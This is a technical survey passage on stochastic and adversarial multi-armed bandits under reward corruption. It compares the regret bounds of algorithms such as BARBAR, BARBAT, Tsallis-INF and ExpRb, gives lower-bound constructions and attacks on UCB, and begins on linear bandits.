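BARBAR's regret bound grows much more slowly with corruption than the layered race's on a problem with ten arms, a million rounds and gaps of √(K/T), about 0.003. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the clean regret is √(KT), or about 3,200. BARBAR's corruption term stays below that until C_inf reaches about 316. The layered race's bound is K^1.5·C_inf·√T, which is ten times the clean regret when C_inf is 1.

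BARBAR can actually incur the factor K in its regret bound. Gupta and colleagues describe a problem in which one arm always gives reward 1 and the others always give 0. The adversary sets the good arm's reward to 0 throughout one late epoch, using a total corruption of about the epoch's length. All the arms then look equally good, so BARBAR schedules as many pulls for each bad arm as for the good one. The next epoch is therefore of order K times as long, and each of the K − 1 bad arms gets order C_inf pulls.

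In the two-arm example with δ = 0.01, λ is about 10,600. The table shows how BARBAR behaves on uncorrupted data, ignoring random fluctuations.

| Epoch | Planned pulls per arm | Measured gap of the worse arm | Floor, 2^(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,600 | 0.038 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 42,500 | 0.069 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 170,000 | 0.084 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 680,000 | 0.092 | 0.0625 |

In the first three epochs the measured gap is below the floor, so both arms get the same gap estimate and the same number of pulls. BARBAR starts to pull the arms at different rates only after the fourth epoch, at round 1.8 million. Over the first million rounds, it does no better than choosing arms at random, and its regret is 50,000. The 133 units of corruption do not change this, because they move the first epoch's averages by less than 0.02.

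At a billion rounds, BARBAR's regret is about 680,000. Over the same number of rounds, plain elimination has a regret of 100 million when an adversary fools it, while Exp3's regret bound is 53,000. On this problem, BARBAR's regret falls below Exp3's bound at roughly half a trillion rounds. A smaller constant in λ would separate the arms sooner, but the theorem wouldn't cover the modified algorithm.

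### Removing the factor K

Gupta and colleagues left open whether the corruption term could fall from K·C_inf to C_inf in general, but they showed that it can, up to logarithms, in several special cases. If the learner knows C_inf, it can run elimination with longer epochs and fill the extra rounds with pulls of the current leader, so that the corruption changes each average very little. Knowing the smallest gap or the best arm's mean also helps. If all the corruption occurs at the start, the learner can restart elimination at rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the later runs use only uncorrupted rewards.

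A 2021 algorithm by Liu, Li and Li for cooperating learners removes the factor K when there is only one learner. Ghaffari, Wang and colleagues also present an algorithm for several learners in *Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2024). It sorts arms into an active set and a bad set instead of giving each arm its own gap-based probability, and it avoids BARBAR's random epoch lengths, which are hard to coordinate across a network.

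*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) fixes BARBAR with a version called BARBAT. BARBAT sets the length of epoch m in advance at about K·λ_m·4^(m−1) rounds, so the adversary can no longer stretch an epoch. The number of rounds given to each arm is still λ_m divided by its squared gap estimate, and the remaining rounds go to the arm that did best in the previous epoch. The epochs are also long enough from the start that C_s units of corruption move an arm's average reward by only about C_s/(K·λ_s·4^(s−1)). Each arm's extra regret therefore falls by a factor of K, and the total is of order C_inf.

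The change carries a risk, since the apparent leader gets most of the pulls and may be a bad arm. Hu and Chen limit this cost by tightening the permitted failure probability from one epoch to the next, where BARBAR uses the same probability throughout. As a result, BARBAT also doesn't need to know T. Its expected regret is of order

C_inf + Σ_a log T · log(KT) / Δ(a) + K log(1/Δ) log(K/Δ) / Δ,

where Δ is the smallest gap. The last term doesn't grow with T. By Hu and Chen's account, the 2024 multi-agent method has a clean term of K log² T / Δ for a single learner, which charges every arm as if it had the smallest gap. With one bad arm at a gap of 0.01 and eight at 0.5, K/Δ is 1,000 and Σ 1/Δ(a) is 116.

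BARBAT's constants are smaller than BARBAR's but still large. It takes about 657,000 rounds to separate the two arms, and its regret over a million rounds is about 42,000. The next table compares BARBAT with the other methods, omitting logarithms from the bounds. The last column is for uncorrupted rewards over a million rounds.

| Algorithm | Needs the budget | Corruption term | Clean term | Two-arm regret |
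|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widened radius, told C = 133 | Yes | KC | Σ 1/Δ(a) | 1,000 |
| Layered race | No | K·C_inf·Σ 1/Δ(a) | Σ 1/Δ(a) | 6,700 |
| BARBAR | No | K·C_inf | Σ 1/Δ(a) | 50,000 |
| BARBAT | No | C_inf | Σ 1/Δ(a) + K/Δ | 42,000 |

Among the three methods that don't need the budget, the layered race has by far the weakest bound but the lowest regret at this scale. Lykouris, Gupta, Wang and their colleagues report no simulations in the papers that introduce or analyse these methods, so readers have only the theory, which gives little guidance on which method to use for a million rounds.

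The epoch structure has also been used beyond the basic bandit. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adapts BARBAR's random pulls to MDPs. Hu and Chen extend BARBAT to settings where the learner picks d arms at once, with a corruption term of d·C_inf, or receives feedback in a limited number of batches. Batching increases the corruption term because the learner takes longer to detect a mistake. With M batches, where M is at most about log T, the term grows by a factor of T^(1/(M+3)), which is about 4 for seven batches and a million rounds.

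Gupta and colleagues also asked whether the log² T in the clean term could be reduced to log T. Hu and Chen leave this question open for BARBAT. Tsallis-INF, a different type of algorithm that solves a small optimization problem in every round, already achieves log T.

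## Algorithms that serve stochastic, corrupted and adversarial rewards alike

Arm elimination with a wider radius, the layered race and BARBAR all assume that most rewards come from fixed distributions. If an adversary controls every reward, their regret bounds are no better than T. Exp3's bound holds for any sequence of rewards, but it grows like √T even when no rewards are corrupted. In *The best of both worlds*, Bubeck and Slivkins (2012) asked whether one algorithm could do well on both stochastic and adversarial rewards without being told which it faces. Ideally, its regret would be of order Σ log T / Δ(a) on stochastic rewards and √(KT) on adversarial ones.

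### Testing and switching

Their own algorithm, SAO, starts by assuming that the rewards are stochastic. With two arms, it plays both equally often until one looks clearly better, then concentrates on that arm and tries the other with a probability that falls like 1/t. After every round it checks that the leading arm's advantage has stayed within a set range and that two different estimates of each arm's mean agree. If a check fails, SAO runs a version of Exp3 for the rest of the game. Its regret is within logarithmic factors of both the stochastic and adversarial targets. Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, later reduced the stochastic part to log T with more delicate tests. Because SAO's switch is permanent, a short burst of false clicks can trip a check and commit the learner to the adversarial rate. Gupta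 and colleagues object that such algorithms treat a nearly stochastic problem as fully adversarial.

Other researchers avoided the switch by adding exploration to Exp3. Zimmert and Seldin report that the regret of the first such algorithm on stochastic rewards grew like log³ T, and that a later improvement reduced this to log² T. Their algorithm, Tsallis-INF, needs neither tests nor added exploration.

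### Tsallis-INF

Like Exp3, Tsallis-INF keeps an estimated total loss L(a) for every arm. Putting all the probability on the arm with the smallest total would make the learner predictable. Follow-the-regularized-leader, the framework behind both Exp3 and Tsallis-INF, therefore adds a term, the regularizer, that favours spreading the probability. In round t, Tsallis-INF picks the distribution w that minimizes

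Σ_a w(a)·L(a) − (4/η_t)·Σ_a √w(a).

The sum of square roots is largest when all arms are equally likely. Up to constants and linear terms, it is the Tsallis entropy with power 1/2, which gives the algorithm its name. The learning rate η_t = 2/√t sets how quickly the estimated losses come to outweigh the regularizer. Each round then has three steps:

1. Give each arm the probability w_t(a) = 4 / (η_t·(L(a) − x))², where x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Newton's method finds it in a few iterations.
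2. Draw an arm from w_t and observe its loss.
3. Update that arm's total as Exp3 does, by adding the loss divided by the arm's probability (importance weighting).

The algorithm doesn't need to know T, the gaps or the amount of corruption. A variant with η_t = 4/√t subtracts 1/2 from the loss before dividing by the arm's probability, then adds it back, except for arms with very small probabilities. This reduces the variance of the loss estimates and improves the leading constants.

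A rough calculation shows why the square root suits stochastic rewards. After t rounds, an arm with gap Δ trails the leader by about Δt in estimated loss. The leader has nearly all the probability, which puts x about √t below its total, so the trailing arm's probability is about

1 / (1 + Δ√t)²,

or roughly 1/(Δ²t) once t is large. Playing it at that rate costs 1/(Δt) per round and log T / Δ in total, which is the stochastic benchmark. With the regularizer of Exp3, the learner would have to tune the regularizer to the unknown gaps to get the same rate.

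The calculation replaces the trailing arm's estimated loss with its average, so it isn't a proof. The learner seldom plays that arm, and dividing by small probabilities gives the estimate a standard deviation of the same order as the lead Δt. Confidence intervals are therefore of little use here, so Zimmert and Seldin used a different method.

### The self-bounding argument

Their proof measures regret on the corrupted rewards. Call this R_corr, and keep R for regret on the clean rewards. Let w_t(a) now stand for the probability of playing arm a in round t, averaged over all the randomness, and let a* be the best arm. Leaving out lower-order terms, the argument runs as follows:

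1. For any losses that the adversary fixes before the draw, the analysis of follow-the-regularized-leader gives R_corr ≤ B·Σ_t Σ_{a≠a*} √(w_t(a)/t), where B is a small constant.
2. The clean regret is R = Σ_t Σ_a Δ(a)·w_t(a). The two scores differ by at most 2·C_inf, so this sum is at most R_corr + 2·C_inf.
3. Write √(w/t) as √(1/(Δt)) · √(Δw) and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to step 1. With U = Σ_a log T / Δ(a), this gives R_corr ≤ B·√(U·(R_corr + 2·C_inf)).
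4. Solve for R_corr, which gives R_corr ≤ B²·U + B·√(2·U·C_inf).

So the regret is of order U + √(U·C_inf). The regret appears on both sides in step 3, but only under a square root on the right, and this keeps it small. (Zimmert and Seldin combine the first two steps with an adjustable multiplier instead of Cauchy–Schwarz, and get the same order.)

Step 1 also covers the adversarial case, so the same algorithm and analysis give both guarantees. The inner sum is at most √(K/t), and summing over t gives at most 2B√(KT), whatever the adversary does.

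For the two-arm example with a million rounds, the Tsallis-INF theorem, with all its constants, bounds the regret by about 750 when rewards are uncorrupted. With C_inf = 133, the bound rises to about 1,010 if regret is measured on the corrupted rewards and 1,280 if it is measured on the clean ones. Elimination with a wider radius had a regret of about 1,220 under an attack of that size, but only because the learner knew the budget. If the adversary controls every reward, the Tsallis-INF bound is about 5,700, more than three times Exp3's 1,670. With two arms, Exp3 therefore still has the smaller worst-case bound once constants are included.

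Corruption affects only step 2, so the proof works in any environment where that inequality holds. This includes settings where all the arms' mean rewards drift up and down together while the gaps stay fixed. In simulations of such settings, Zimmert and Seldin found almost linear regret for UCB and for Thompson sampling, a Bayesian method that plays each arm with its current probability of being the best, while the regret of Tsallis-INF stayed logarithmic. On ordinary stochastic rewards with means near 1/2, Tsallis-INF did slightly worse than Thompson sampling and much better than UCB and Exp3.

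### Several best arms

The sum in step 1 leaves out the best arm. Its contribution is proportional to √w·(1 − w), which is at most 1 − w, the total probability of the other arms, so the proof can bound it using their probabilities. This works for only one arm. If a second arm is equally good, its gap is 0 and step 3 divides by zero. Zimmert and Seldin therefore assumed a unique best arm before corruption, although ties appeared to do no harm in their simulations.

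Ito removed the assumption of a unique best arm for Tsallis-INF in a separate 2021 paper. Jin, Liu and Luo (2023), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees for Multi-Armed Bandits*, state his bound as the earlier one plus K + D, where D measures how far the adversary drives the tied arms apart. D is zero when rewards are uncorrupted but can be as large as C_inf, so with ties the corruption term may again be linear. Jin and colleagues also removed the assumption for a broad family of regularizers, including the entropy used by Exp3, by giving each arm its own learning rate.

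### How tight the square root is

Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, kept the algorithm and sharpened the proof. With S = Σ 1/Δ(a), they reduce the corruption term from √(S·C_inf·log T) to

√(S·C_inf·log(KT / (S·C_inf))),

where the logarithm counts as 1 if it would be smaller. The logarithm shrinks as corruption grows, and the bound turns smoothly into √(KT) when C_inf reaches about KT/S. Their result also holds for any other algorithm that satisfies an inequality like step 1, including one for Markov decision processes.

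The refinement's practical gain is modest. With ten arms over a million rounds, where one arm has a mean reward of 0.6 and the other nine have 0.5, it lowers the regret bound at C_inf = 10,000 from about 14,900 to 12,800, with all constants included. The same algorithm's adversarial guarantee is about 7,700, which is lower than both.

Ito proved that the square root itself can't be improved. For at least four arms and any gap Δ below 1/4, every algorithm has a corrupted regret of at least order

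min{ K/Δ + √(K·C_inf/Δ), √(KT) }

in some environment. When all the gaps are equal, this matches the upper bound except for logarithmic factors in T. To force this regret, the adversary makes the arms harder to tell apart. It shrinks the gap from Δ to Δ′ = √(KΔ/C_inf) for the first C_inf/Δ rounds, which costs less than C_inf in total. A learner needs order K/Δ′² rounds to detect a gap of Δ′, and that is exactly how long the shrinking lasts. In the ten-arm problem with C_inf = 1,000, the adversary reduces the gap from 0.1 to about 0.032 for 10,000 rounds.

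### Square root or linear?

A corruption term of √(U·C_inf) is compatible with an adversary forcing clean regret of order C_inf, because the first applies to regret on the corrupted rewards and the second to regret on the clean rewards. During the shrinking attack's 10,000 rounds, the learner can't avoid playing bad arms a constant fraction of the time. Each such play adds 0.032 to the corrupted regret, for a total of order 316, which is √(K·C_inf/Δ). The same plays each add 0.1 to the clean regret, for a total of order 1,000, which is the whole corruption budget.

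Since √(U·C_inf) is at most the average of U and C_inf, the Tsallis-INF bound on the clean score is of order U + C_inf. BARBAR's bound has an extra factor of K in its corruption term and an extra logarithm in its clean term. The next table compares the two bounds, without constants, on the ten-arm problem, where U is about 1,240. It uses the smaller of U + √(U·C_inf) and √(KT) for Tsallis-INF, and the bound on expected regret, K·C_inf + Σ log²(KT)/Δ(a), for BARBAR.

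| C_inf | Tsallis-INF, corrupted score | Tsallis-INF, clean score | BARBAR, clean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,240 | 1,240 | 23,400 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 1,800 | 24,400 |
| 1,000 | 2,360 | 4,360 | 33,400 |
| 10,000 | 3,160 | 23,160 | 123,400 |

BARBAR's last figure is uninformative as a bound, because always playing a bad arm would lose only 100,000. Including the constants widens the difference between BARBAR and Tsallis-INF. With δ = 0.01, BARBAR would still be choosing uniformly among the ten arms after a million rounds, and its regret would be 90,000. At C_inf = 1,000, the full bound for Tsallis-INF is about 7,400 when regret is measured on the corrupted rewards and 9,400 when it is measured on the clean ones.

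One advantage of BARBAR is that its bound holds with high probability. The bound for Tsallis-INF is on pseudo-regret, an average in which lucky runs can offset disastrous ones. When regret is measured on the corrupted rewards, a run can have negative regret if the learner changes arms at the right moment and beats every fixed arm. Auer and Chiang proved that this weakness is unavoidable for any learner whose stochastic pseudo-regret is at most of order (log T)^(2−ε) for some fixed ε > 0. Such a learner explores so little that it may not notice when an adversary improves a neglected arm. The probability of missing the change is small but falls more slowly than any fixed power of 1/T, and the regret in that event is nearly linear in T. An adaptive adversary can also prevent the lucky runs, which makes the expected regret nearly linear too.

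Lykouris and colleagues adapted this construction to corruption. They show that if a learner has pseudo-regret of order log T / Δ on uncorrupted rewards, some corrupted instances make its regret linear in the corruption budget with constant probability, even when regret is measured on the corrupted rewards. This is also consistent with the √C_inf rate, which bounds only the average regret.

### Why a strong adversary breaks the guarantee

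Step 1 of the proof requires the adversary to fix the losses before the learner draws an arm. Ito notes that otherwise the loss depends on the draw and the importance-weighted estimates are no longer correct on average.

The damage can be large. In the two-arm example, after 10,000 rounds the learner draws the worse arm with probability about 1/121, and that arm's estimated total loss is about 1,000 higher than the better arm's. If the learner draws the worse arm and a strong adversary changes its loss from 1 to 0, that one unit of corruption lowers the arm's estimated total by 121. About eight such changes roughly halve the gap. To match the average effect of one such change, a weak adversary would have to plan the same change in about 121 rounds.

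The bound still holds in terms of C_inf, but C_inf can be far larger than C against a strong adversary. Di and Gu study the separate problem of strong corruption added to adversarial losses in linear bandits.

### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers extend the approach to more complex bandit problems. *Multi-Play Combinatorial Semi-Bandit Problem* (2025) lets the learner play several arms in a round, some more than once, and includes a bound for corrupted stochastic rewards. In *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025), the learner pays to see losses. Regret on adversarial losses then grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T, but logarithmic regret on stochastic losses remains possible, and the guarantees extend to corruption. By contrast, *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026), on semi-bandits with a protected baseline, assumes independent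 and identically distributed rewards in its stochastic case, which rules out adversarial corruption.

*Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) addresses a weakness of earlier methods for linear bandits, where playing one action also gives information about others. The regret needed to identify the best action can therefore be far below the level implied by the smallest gap Δ. With K actions, the paper's algorithm has stochastic regret of order c*·log T, up to a factor of log K, where c* is the regret needed for identification per unit of log T. It keeps the √T adversarial rate without testing or switching.

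Zhao and Tan show that corruption can add more to regret than the hoped-for √(c*·C_inf). They construct problems in which c* stays bounded while the gap Δ shrinks, and corruption forces a regret of order √(C_inf/Δ) over long enough horizons. The corruption term in their own upper bound grows like √C_inf/Δ^(129/256), so its exponent on 1/Δ exceeds the lower bound's by 1/256. With infinitely many actions, even the √C_inf rate can fail. They give a two-dimensional problem in which a corruption budget of about √T forces every learner to incur regret of at least order C_inf^(2/3).

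## What no bandit learner can tolerate

Ito's shrinking attack limits how low regret can go on the corrupted rewards. A simpler attack sets a higher limit on the clean rewards, even if the adversary is weak and the learner knows the budget. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but the adversary makes both give 0 for the first C rounds. Lykouris and colleagues point out that the learner can only guess during those rounds, so its regret over them averages C/2.

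The same trick works in a contextual bandit, where the learner sees information called the context before each choice. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses a context x drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. One arm always gives a reward of 0. The other gives x in every round or −x in every round, and the learner isn't told which. If the adversary makes every reward appear to be 0 for C rounds, either choice loses |x|/2 per round, averaged over the two cases, for an expected total loss of C/4.

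### Regret on the corrupted rewards

The C/2 argument doesn't carry over to the corrupted score, because the two arms yield the same reward during those C rounds. Lykouris and colleagues adapt Auer and Chiang's construction for that score. They consider any learner whose pseudo-regret on clean rewards is of order log T / Δ, facing an arm A with mean 1/2 − Δ and an arm B with mean 1/2.

1. The learner pulls A at most order log T / Δ² times.
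2. Divide the game into stretches that each end three times as late as they begin. There are order log T of them, so during at least one, say from round C to round 3C, the learner pulls A only order 1/Δ² times on average. That number doesn't grow with T.
3. Now let A's true mean be 1/2 + Δ. The adversary lowers it to 1/2 − Δ for the first C rounds and then stops.
4. Up to round C, the learner sees what it would see if A were the worse arm. From C to 3C it pulls A so seldom that, with constant probability, it doesn't notice the change.
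5. On the corrupted score, playing B gains about ΔC in the first C rounds and loses about 2ΔC in the next 2C. The regret is therefore of order C.

The constant probability can be tiny. With Δ = 0.1, a learner that matches the Lai–Robbins bound pulls A about 55 times per stretch, and the proof guarantees a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. That figure assumes the least favourable rewards throughout. A typical record of 55 pulls at mean 0.4 has 22 ones, and such a record is about 1 percent, or (2/3)¹¹ times, as likely at mean 0.6 as at mean 0.4.

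A weaker version of the result covers learners with pseudo-regret of order (log T)^(1+a) for any a below 1. It does not cover BARBAR or the layered race, whose log² T terms correspond to a = 1.

### The factor K under a strong adversary

Against a strong adversary, the unavoidable regret rises from order C to order KC. Wang and colleagues prove this for every bandit algorithm when T exceeds KC. A small example shows why K appears. One of K arms, chosen uniformly at random, always gives reward 1, and the others give 0. Whenever the learner pulls the good arm, the adversary changes the reward to 0, until its total corruption reaches C. The learner therefore sees only zeros until it has pulled the good arm more than C times. In the first KC/2 rounds, it can pull fewer than half of the arms that often. So with probability at least 1/2, it has pulled the good arm at most C times and its regret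 is at least (K/2 − 1)·C. With ten arms and C = 133, this lower bound is 532.

If the learner randomizes, a weak adversary must use one unit of corruption in every round to keep the rewards disguised, so its C units last only C rounds.

Elimination with a widened radius has a corruption term of order KC, so this lower bound is tight up to constants when the corruption budget is known.

### A budget the size of the clean regret

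If the learner doesn't know the budget, a strong adversary can do much more damage. Suppose two arms have means 0.6 and 0.5, and the learner's regret on clean rewards is at most 1,000 over a million rounds. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.1 to the regret, so the learner pulls it at most 10,000 times.

If that arm's true mean is instead 0.7, it is the better arm. Whenever the learner pulls it, the adversary changes just enough 1s to 0s to make the rewards look like draws with mean 0.5. The learner sees the same data as before, so it behaves the same way. The adversary changes the reward in about 2,000 rounds (0.2 percent), and the learner loses 0.1 in each of the other 990,000 rounds, for a total regret of 99,000. If the arm's true mean is 0.61, the adversary needs to change only about 1,100 rewards (0.11 percent of rounds). The regret is then 9,900, which is smaller but still linear in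 T.

A learner with clean regret R pulls the worse arm at most R/Δ times, where Δ is the gap between the arms. Disguising each pull takes 2Δ of corruption, so a total budget of 2R is enough, whatever the gap. Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues (2020) proved this in *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* for clean regret bounds that hold with high probability.

With more arms, the attack needs fewer changes. In the construction by He and colleagues, one arm pays 1/4 and the other K − 1 arms pay 1/8. At least one of the worse arms gets no more than an average share of the learner's mistaken pulls. The adversary makes that arm truly pay 3/8 but lowers the reward the learner sees to 1/8. With probability at least 1/2, this takes at most 16R/(K − 1) changes of size 1/4. For 17 arms and R = 1,000, the limit is 1,000 changes, or 0.1 percent of a million rounds, and the regret is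 about 125,000.

Randomizing doesn't help against a strong adversary, though a weak one would then need about 200,000 units of C_inf to create the same disguise. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) shows that asking for a guarantee with high probability, rather than on average, doesn't avoid the problem either.

A learner designed for a known corruption budget can withstand the attack within that budget, but its clean regret is higher. In the two-arm example, elimination with C = 2,000 built into its confidence radius has a clean regret of about 5,800. The same attack would then require about 11,600 in corruption, far more than the budget the learner was designed for.

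The argument also works outside bandits. In Lipschitz contextual search, the learner guesses the value of an unknown smooth function and finds out only whether the guess was too high or too low. *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (2023) proves that corruption equal to twice the clean regret is again enough to force linear regret if the learner doesn't know the corruption budget.

### Cheaper attacks on particular algorithms

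An adversary can mislead any learner with total corruption equal to twice the learner's clean regret, but common algorithms can be misled with much less. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) shows that total corruption of order log T is enough against UCB and against ε-greedy, which usually plays the apparent best arm but sometimes tries a random one.

Zuo's *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reduced the corruption needed to attack UCB to order √(log T) per arm, and proved that no attack can improve on this by more than a factor of order log log T. If the adversary knows T, it can wait for UCB's first pull of each unwanted arm and lower that reward by a little over 3σ√(log T), where σ measures the noise. UCB then almost certainly never returns to the arm. With σ = 1, the reduction is about 11 units at a million rounds and 14 at a billion.

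A change that large is possible only if rewards have no fixed range. With rewards between 0 and 1, the attack on UCB at the start of this report set 56 rewards to zero, using about 34 units of corruption. Against ε-greedy, Zuo proved a lower bound of order Δ log T on the corruption needed, because random exploration keeps returning to the attacked arm and the adversary has to keep corrupting its rewards.

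These attacks all assume a strong adversary. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) notes that research on robust bandits typically assumes a weaker adversary than research on attacks does. The guarantees of BARBAR and Tsallis-INF therefore don't cover the attacks in this section.

### The trade-off when the budget is unknown

Suppose an algorithm doesn't know C but has regret of order T^α + C^β for every C. With C = 0, its clean regret is of order T^α. A strong adversary with a budget of that order can then force regret of order T, so the bound has to allow for it:

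T^α + (T^α)^β ≥ order T, which requires αβ ≥ 1, or β ≥ 1/α.

An algorithm with clean regret of order √T therefore can't have a corruption term that grows more slowly than C². For bounds of the form T^α·C^β, the same substitution gives β ≥ 1/α − 1. Wang and colleagues state both results and also rule out any bound that adds a power of C to a power of log T, which is the form algorithms achieve against a weak adversary.

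A learner can tolerate more corruption if it is allowed more clean regret. Over a million rounds with α = 1/2, the clean regret and the corruption budget that breaks the algorithm are both about 1,000, ignoring constants. With α = 3/4, both are about 32,000.

### Algorithms that meet the limits

For a known budget, elimination's bound of Σ log T / Δ(a) + KC becomes useless when some gaps are tiny. Wang and colleagues fix this by stopping elimination once the surviving arms are almost equally good, because telling them apart would add more regret than it avoids. One version has regret of order √(KT log T) + KC, which matches the lower bound up to the logarithm. Another, with a different stopping rule, has regret of order √(KT(log T + C)), which is larger except when KC exceeds T and both bounds are vacuous.

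When the corruption budget C is unknown, the simplest approach is to guess it. He et al. do this for linear bandits, and the idea also works for elimination with a stopping rule. If the learner assumes a budget of √(T/K), its regret is of order √(KT), up to logarithms, for every C up to that value, but it has no guarantee for larger C.

Phased elimination with a shrinking assumed corruption budget has regret of order √(KT) + KC². The C² term arises once the assumed budget drops below the true C. In Bogunovic and colleagues' version, this happens only when phases are longer than about T/C rounds. Each arm then gets at least T/(KC) pulls per phase, so C units of corruption can shift an arm's average reward by at most KC²/T, which adds up to KC² regret over T rounds.

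Bogunovic and colleagues tested their version of phased elimination on a linear problem with 50 arms, 40,000 rounds and C = 150, and started the attack once the assumed budget had fallen below C. The algorithm's average regret ended close to that of Thompson sampling and LinUCB, a linear form of UCB. In the worst two of ten runs, however, the regret of those two methods grew linearly, while that of phased elimination levelled off.

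The third approach is model selection. Wang and colleagues run about log₂ T copies of elimination, each with a different assumed budget, and a master algorithm learns which copy to follow. Depending on the master algorithm, the expected regret is of order KC√T or √(KC)·T^(2/3). Wei and colleagues have a method that removes the need to know C_inf with little added regret, but it doesn't work here because it requires the adversary to fix its corruption before the master draws a copy.

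The table compares the four bounds for two arms and a million rounds, without constants or logarithms. A dash marks a bound of at least T, which guarantees nothing.

| C | Fixed guess of 707 | Phased, √(KT) + KC² | Selection, KC√T | Selection, √(KC)·T^(2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,830 | 1,420 | 2,000 | 14,100 |
| 10 | 2,830 | 1,610 | 20,000 | 44,700 |
| 100 | 2,830 | 21,400 | 200,000 | 141,000 |
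| 500 | 2,830 | 501,000 | – | 316,000 |
| 1,000 | – | – | – | 447,000 |
| 5,000 | – | – | – | – |

Phased elimination has a smaller bound than the KC√T method at every C where either gives a guarantee. The T^(2/3) method has a smaller bound than phased elimination once C exceeds about 370, and it gives a guarantee up to C = 5,000, but its clean regret is ten times as large.

In these worst-case terms, adapting to C gains nothing over a fixed guess. A guess of 707 gives a bound within a factor of two of phased elimination's at small C and far better at large C. A guess of 5,000 gives a bound of about 11,400 for every C up to 5,000, below the T^(2/3) method's bound throughout that range. The C² term is tight only among bounds of the form T^α + C^β. With a fixed guess, regret can stay flat almost up to the budget at which linear regret becomes unavoidable.

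### When the true rewards are adversarial too

In *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions*, Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues (2020) combine two opponents. One fixes all the true rewards before the game, in any pattern, and the other is a strong adversary with budget C. Their example is a network that learns which route is fastest. Delays vary with no stable distribution, and an attacker who detects the chosen route floods it with dummy packets.

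If a learner has regret of order √T on every two-armed problem without an attack, then for any κ between 0 and 1/8, an attacker with a corruption budget of order T^(1/2+2κ) can force regret of order T^(1−κ). With κ = 0.05 and a million rounds, the budget is about 4,000 and the regret about 500,000, ignoring constants. The proof uses ordinary stochastic rewards, so the result also applies to stochastic bandits. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that an attacker can make any learner with sublinear regret choose the attacker's preferred arm in almost every round, using total corruption that is sublinear in T.

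If the learner knows C, Yang and colleagues' algorithm ExpRb keeps regret low. It is a version of Exp3 that works with rewards instead of losses. As with Tsallis-INF, one unit of corruption counts for 1/p in the estimated total of an arm pulled with probability p. ExpRb compensates for this in advance:

1. For each arm, keep a number q that starts at 1 and records how low a probability the algorithm has already compensated for.
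2. If it pulls the arm at a probability p below q, add a bonus of C(1 − p/q), or 1 if that is smaller, to the observed reward before dividing by p.
3. Lower q to p, or to (1 − 1/C)·q if that is higher.

Ignoring the cap of 1, each bonus raises the arm's estimated total by C(1/p − 1/q). These increases telescope to about C/p_min, where p_min is the lowest probability at which the algorithm has pulled the arm. The adversary can't have lowered the estimated total by more than that, because each unit of corruption lowers it by at most 1/p_min. The bonuses themselves add up to at most C·ln(1/p_min) per arm, because each is at most C·ln(q/p). A small amount of uniform exploration keeps p_min from getting too low.

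The regret is then of order √(KT log K) + KC log T. With two arms, a million rounds and C = 133, the two terms are about 1,180 and 3,680, ignoring constants. Yang and colleagues leave open whether a learner needs to know the budget to get sublinear regret. Their analysis holds for any parameter at least as large as C, so a learner that sets it to T^(3/4) has sublinear regret for every budget up to T^(3/4), but its regret is about T^(3/4) even without corruption.

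The last table summarizes the limits for stochastic rewards, with most logarithms omitted. The learner's regret, R, is measured on the clean rewards.

| Adversary | Budget | Lowest possible corruption cost | Regret achieved | Budget that forces linear regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Known | C_inf | Σ log T / Δ(a) + C_inf | Order T |
| Weak | Unknown | C_inf | Σ log T / Δ(a) + C_inf | Order T |
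| Strong | Known | KC | Σ log T / Δ(a) + KC | Order T/K |
| Strong | Unknown | KC, then linear regret | √(KT) for C up to √(T/K) | Order R/K |

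## Linear, contextual and kernelized bandits

A strong adversary can force regret of order KC on a learner with K unrelated arms, which is too much for a platform with 10,000 advertisements. Such platforms normally describe each advertisement by a few features, such as its topic and price, and estimate how each feature affects the reward. The regret then depends mainly on the number of features. But a corrupted reward can now distort the estimates for many advertisements, including ones whose rewards the adversary never touched.

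In a linear bandit, each action is a vector x of d features with mean reward θ·x, where θ is an unknown vector of weights. The K-armed bandit is the special case in which d = K and the vector for action a has a 1 in position a and 0 everywhere else. The set of actions is the same in every round of a linear bandit, but it changes from round to round in a linear contextual bandit. For example, an advertisement's features may depend on the user who sees it, so the learner may never see the same vector twice. Regret in the contextual setting compares each choice with the best action available in that round. The results below assume that vectors have length at most 1 and that the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

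### How a false reward moves a regression

Learners usually estimate θ by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty λ on large weights. After rewards r_i for actions x_i, the estimate is

θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ_i x_i r_i, where V = λI + Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ.

The matrix V records how much data the learner has in each direction. If an adversary adds c_i to one reward, the estimate moves by V⁻¹x_i c_i, which is large when the learner has seldom explored the direction of x_i.

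Suppose a learner with two features and λ = 1 has played (1, 0) 10,000 times and (0, 1) four times. The diagonal entries of V are then 10,001 and 5. Corrupting one reward of the first action by 1 changes the first estimated weight by 1/10,001, while the same corruption to a reward of the second action changes the second weight by 1/5, about 2,000 times as much.

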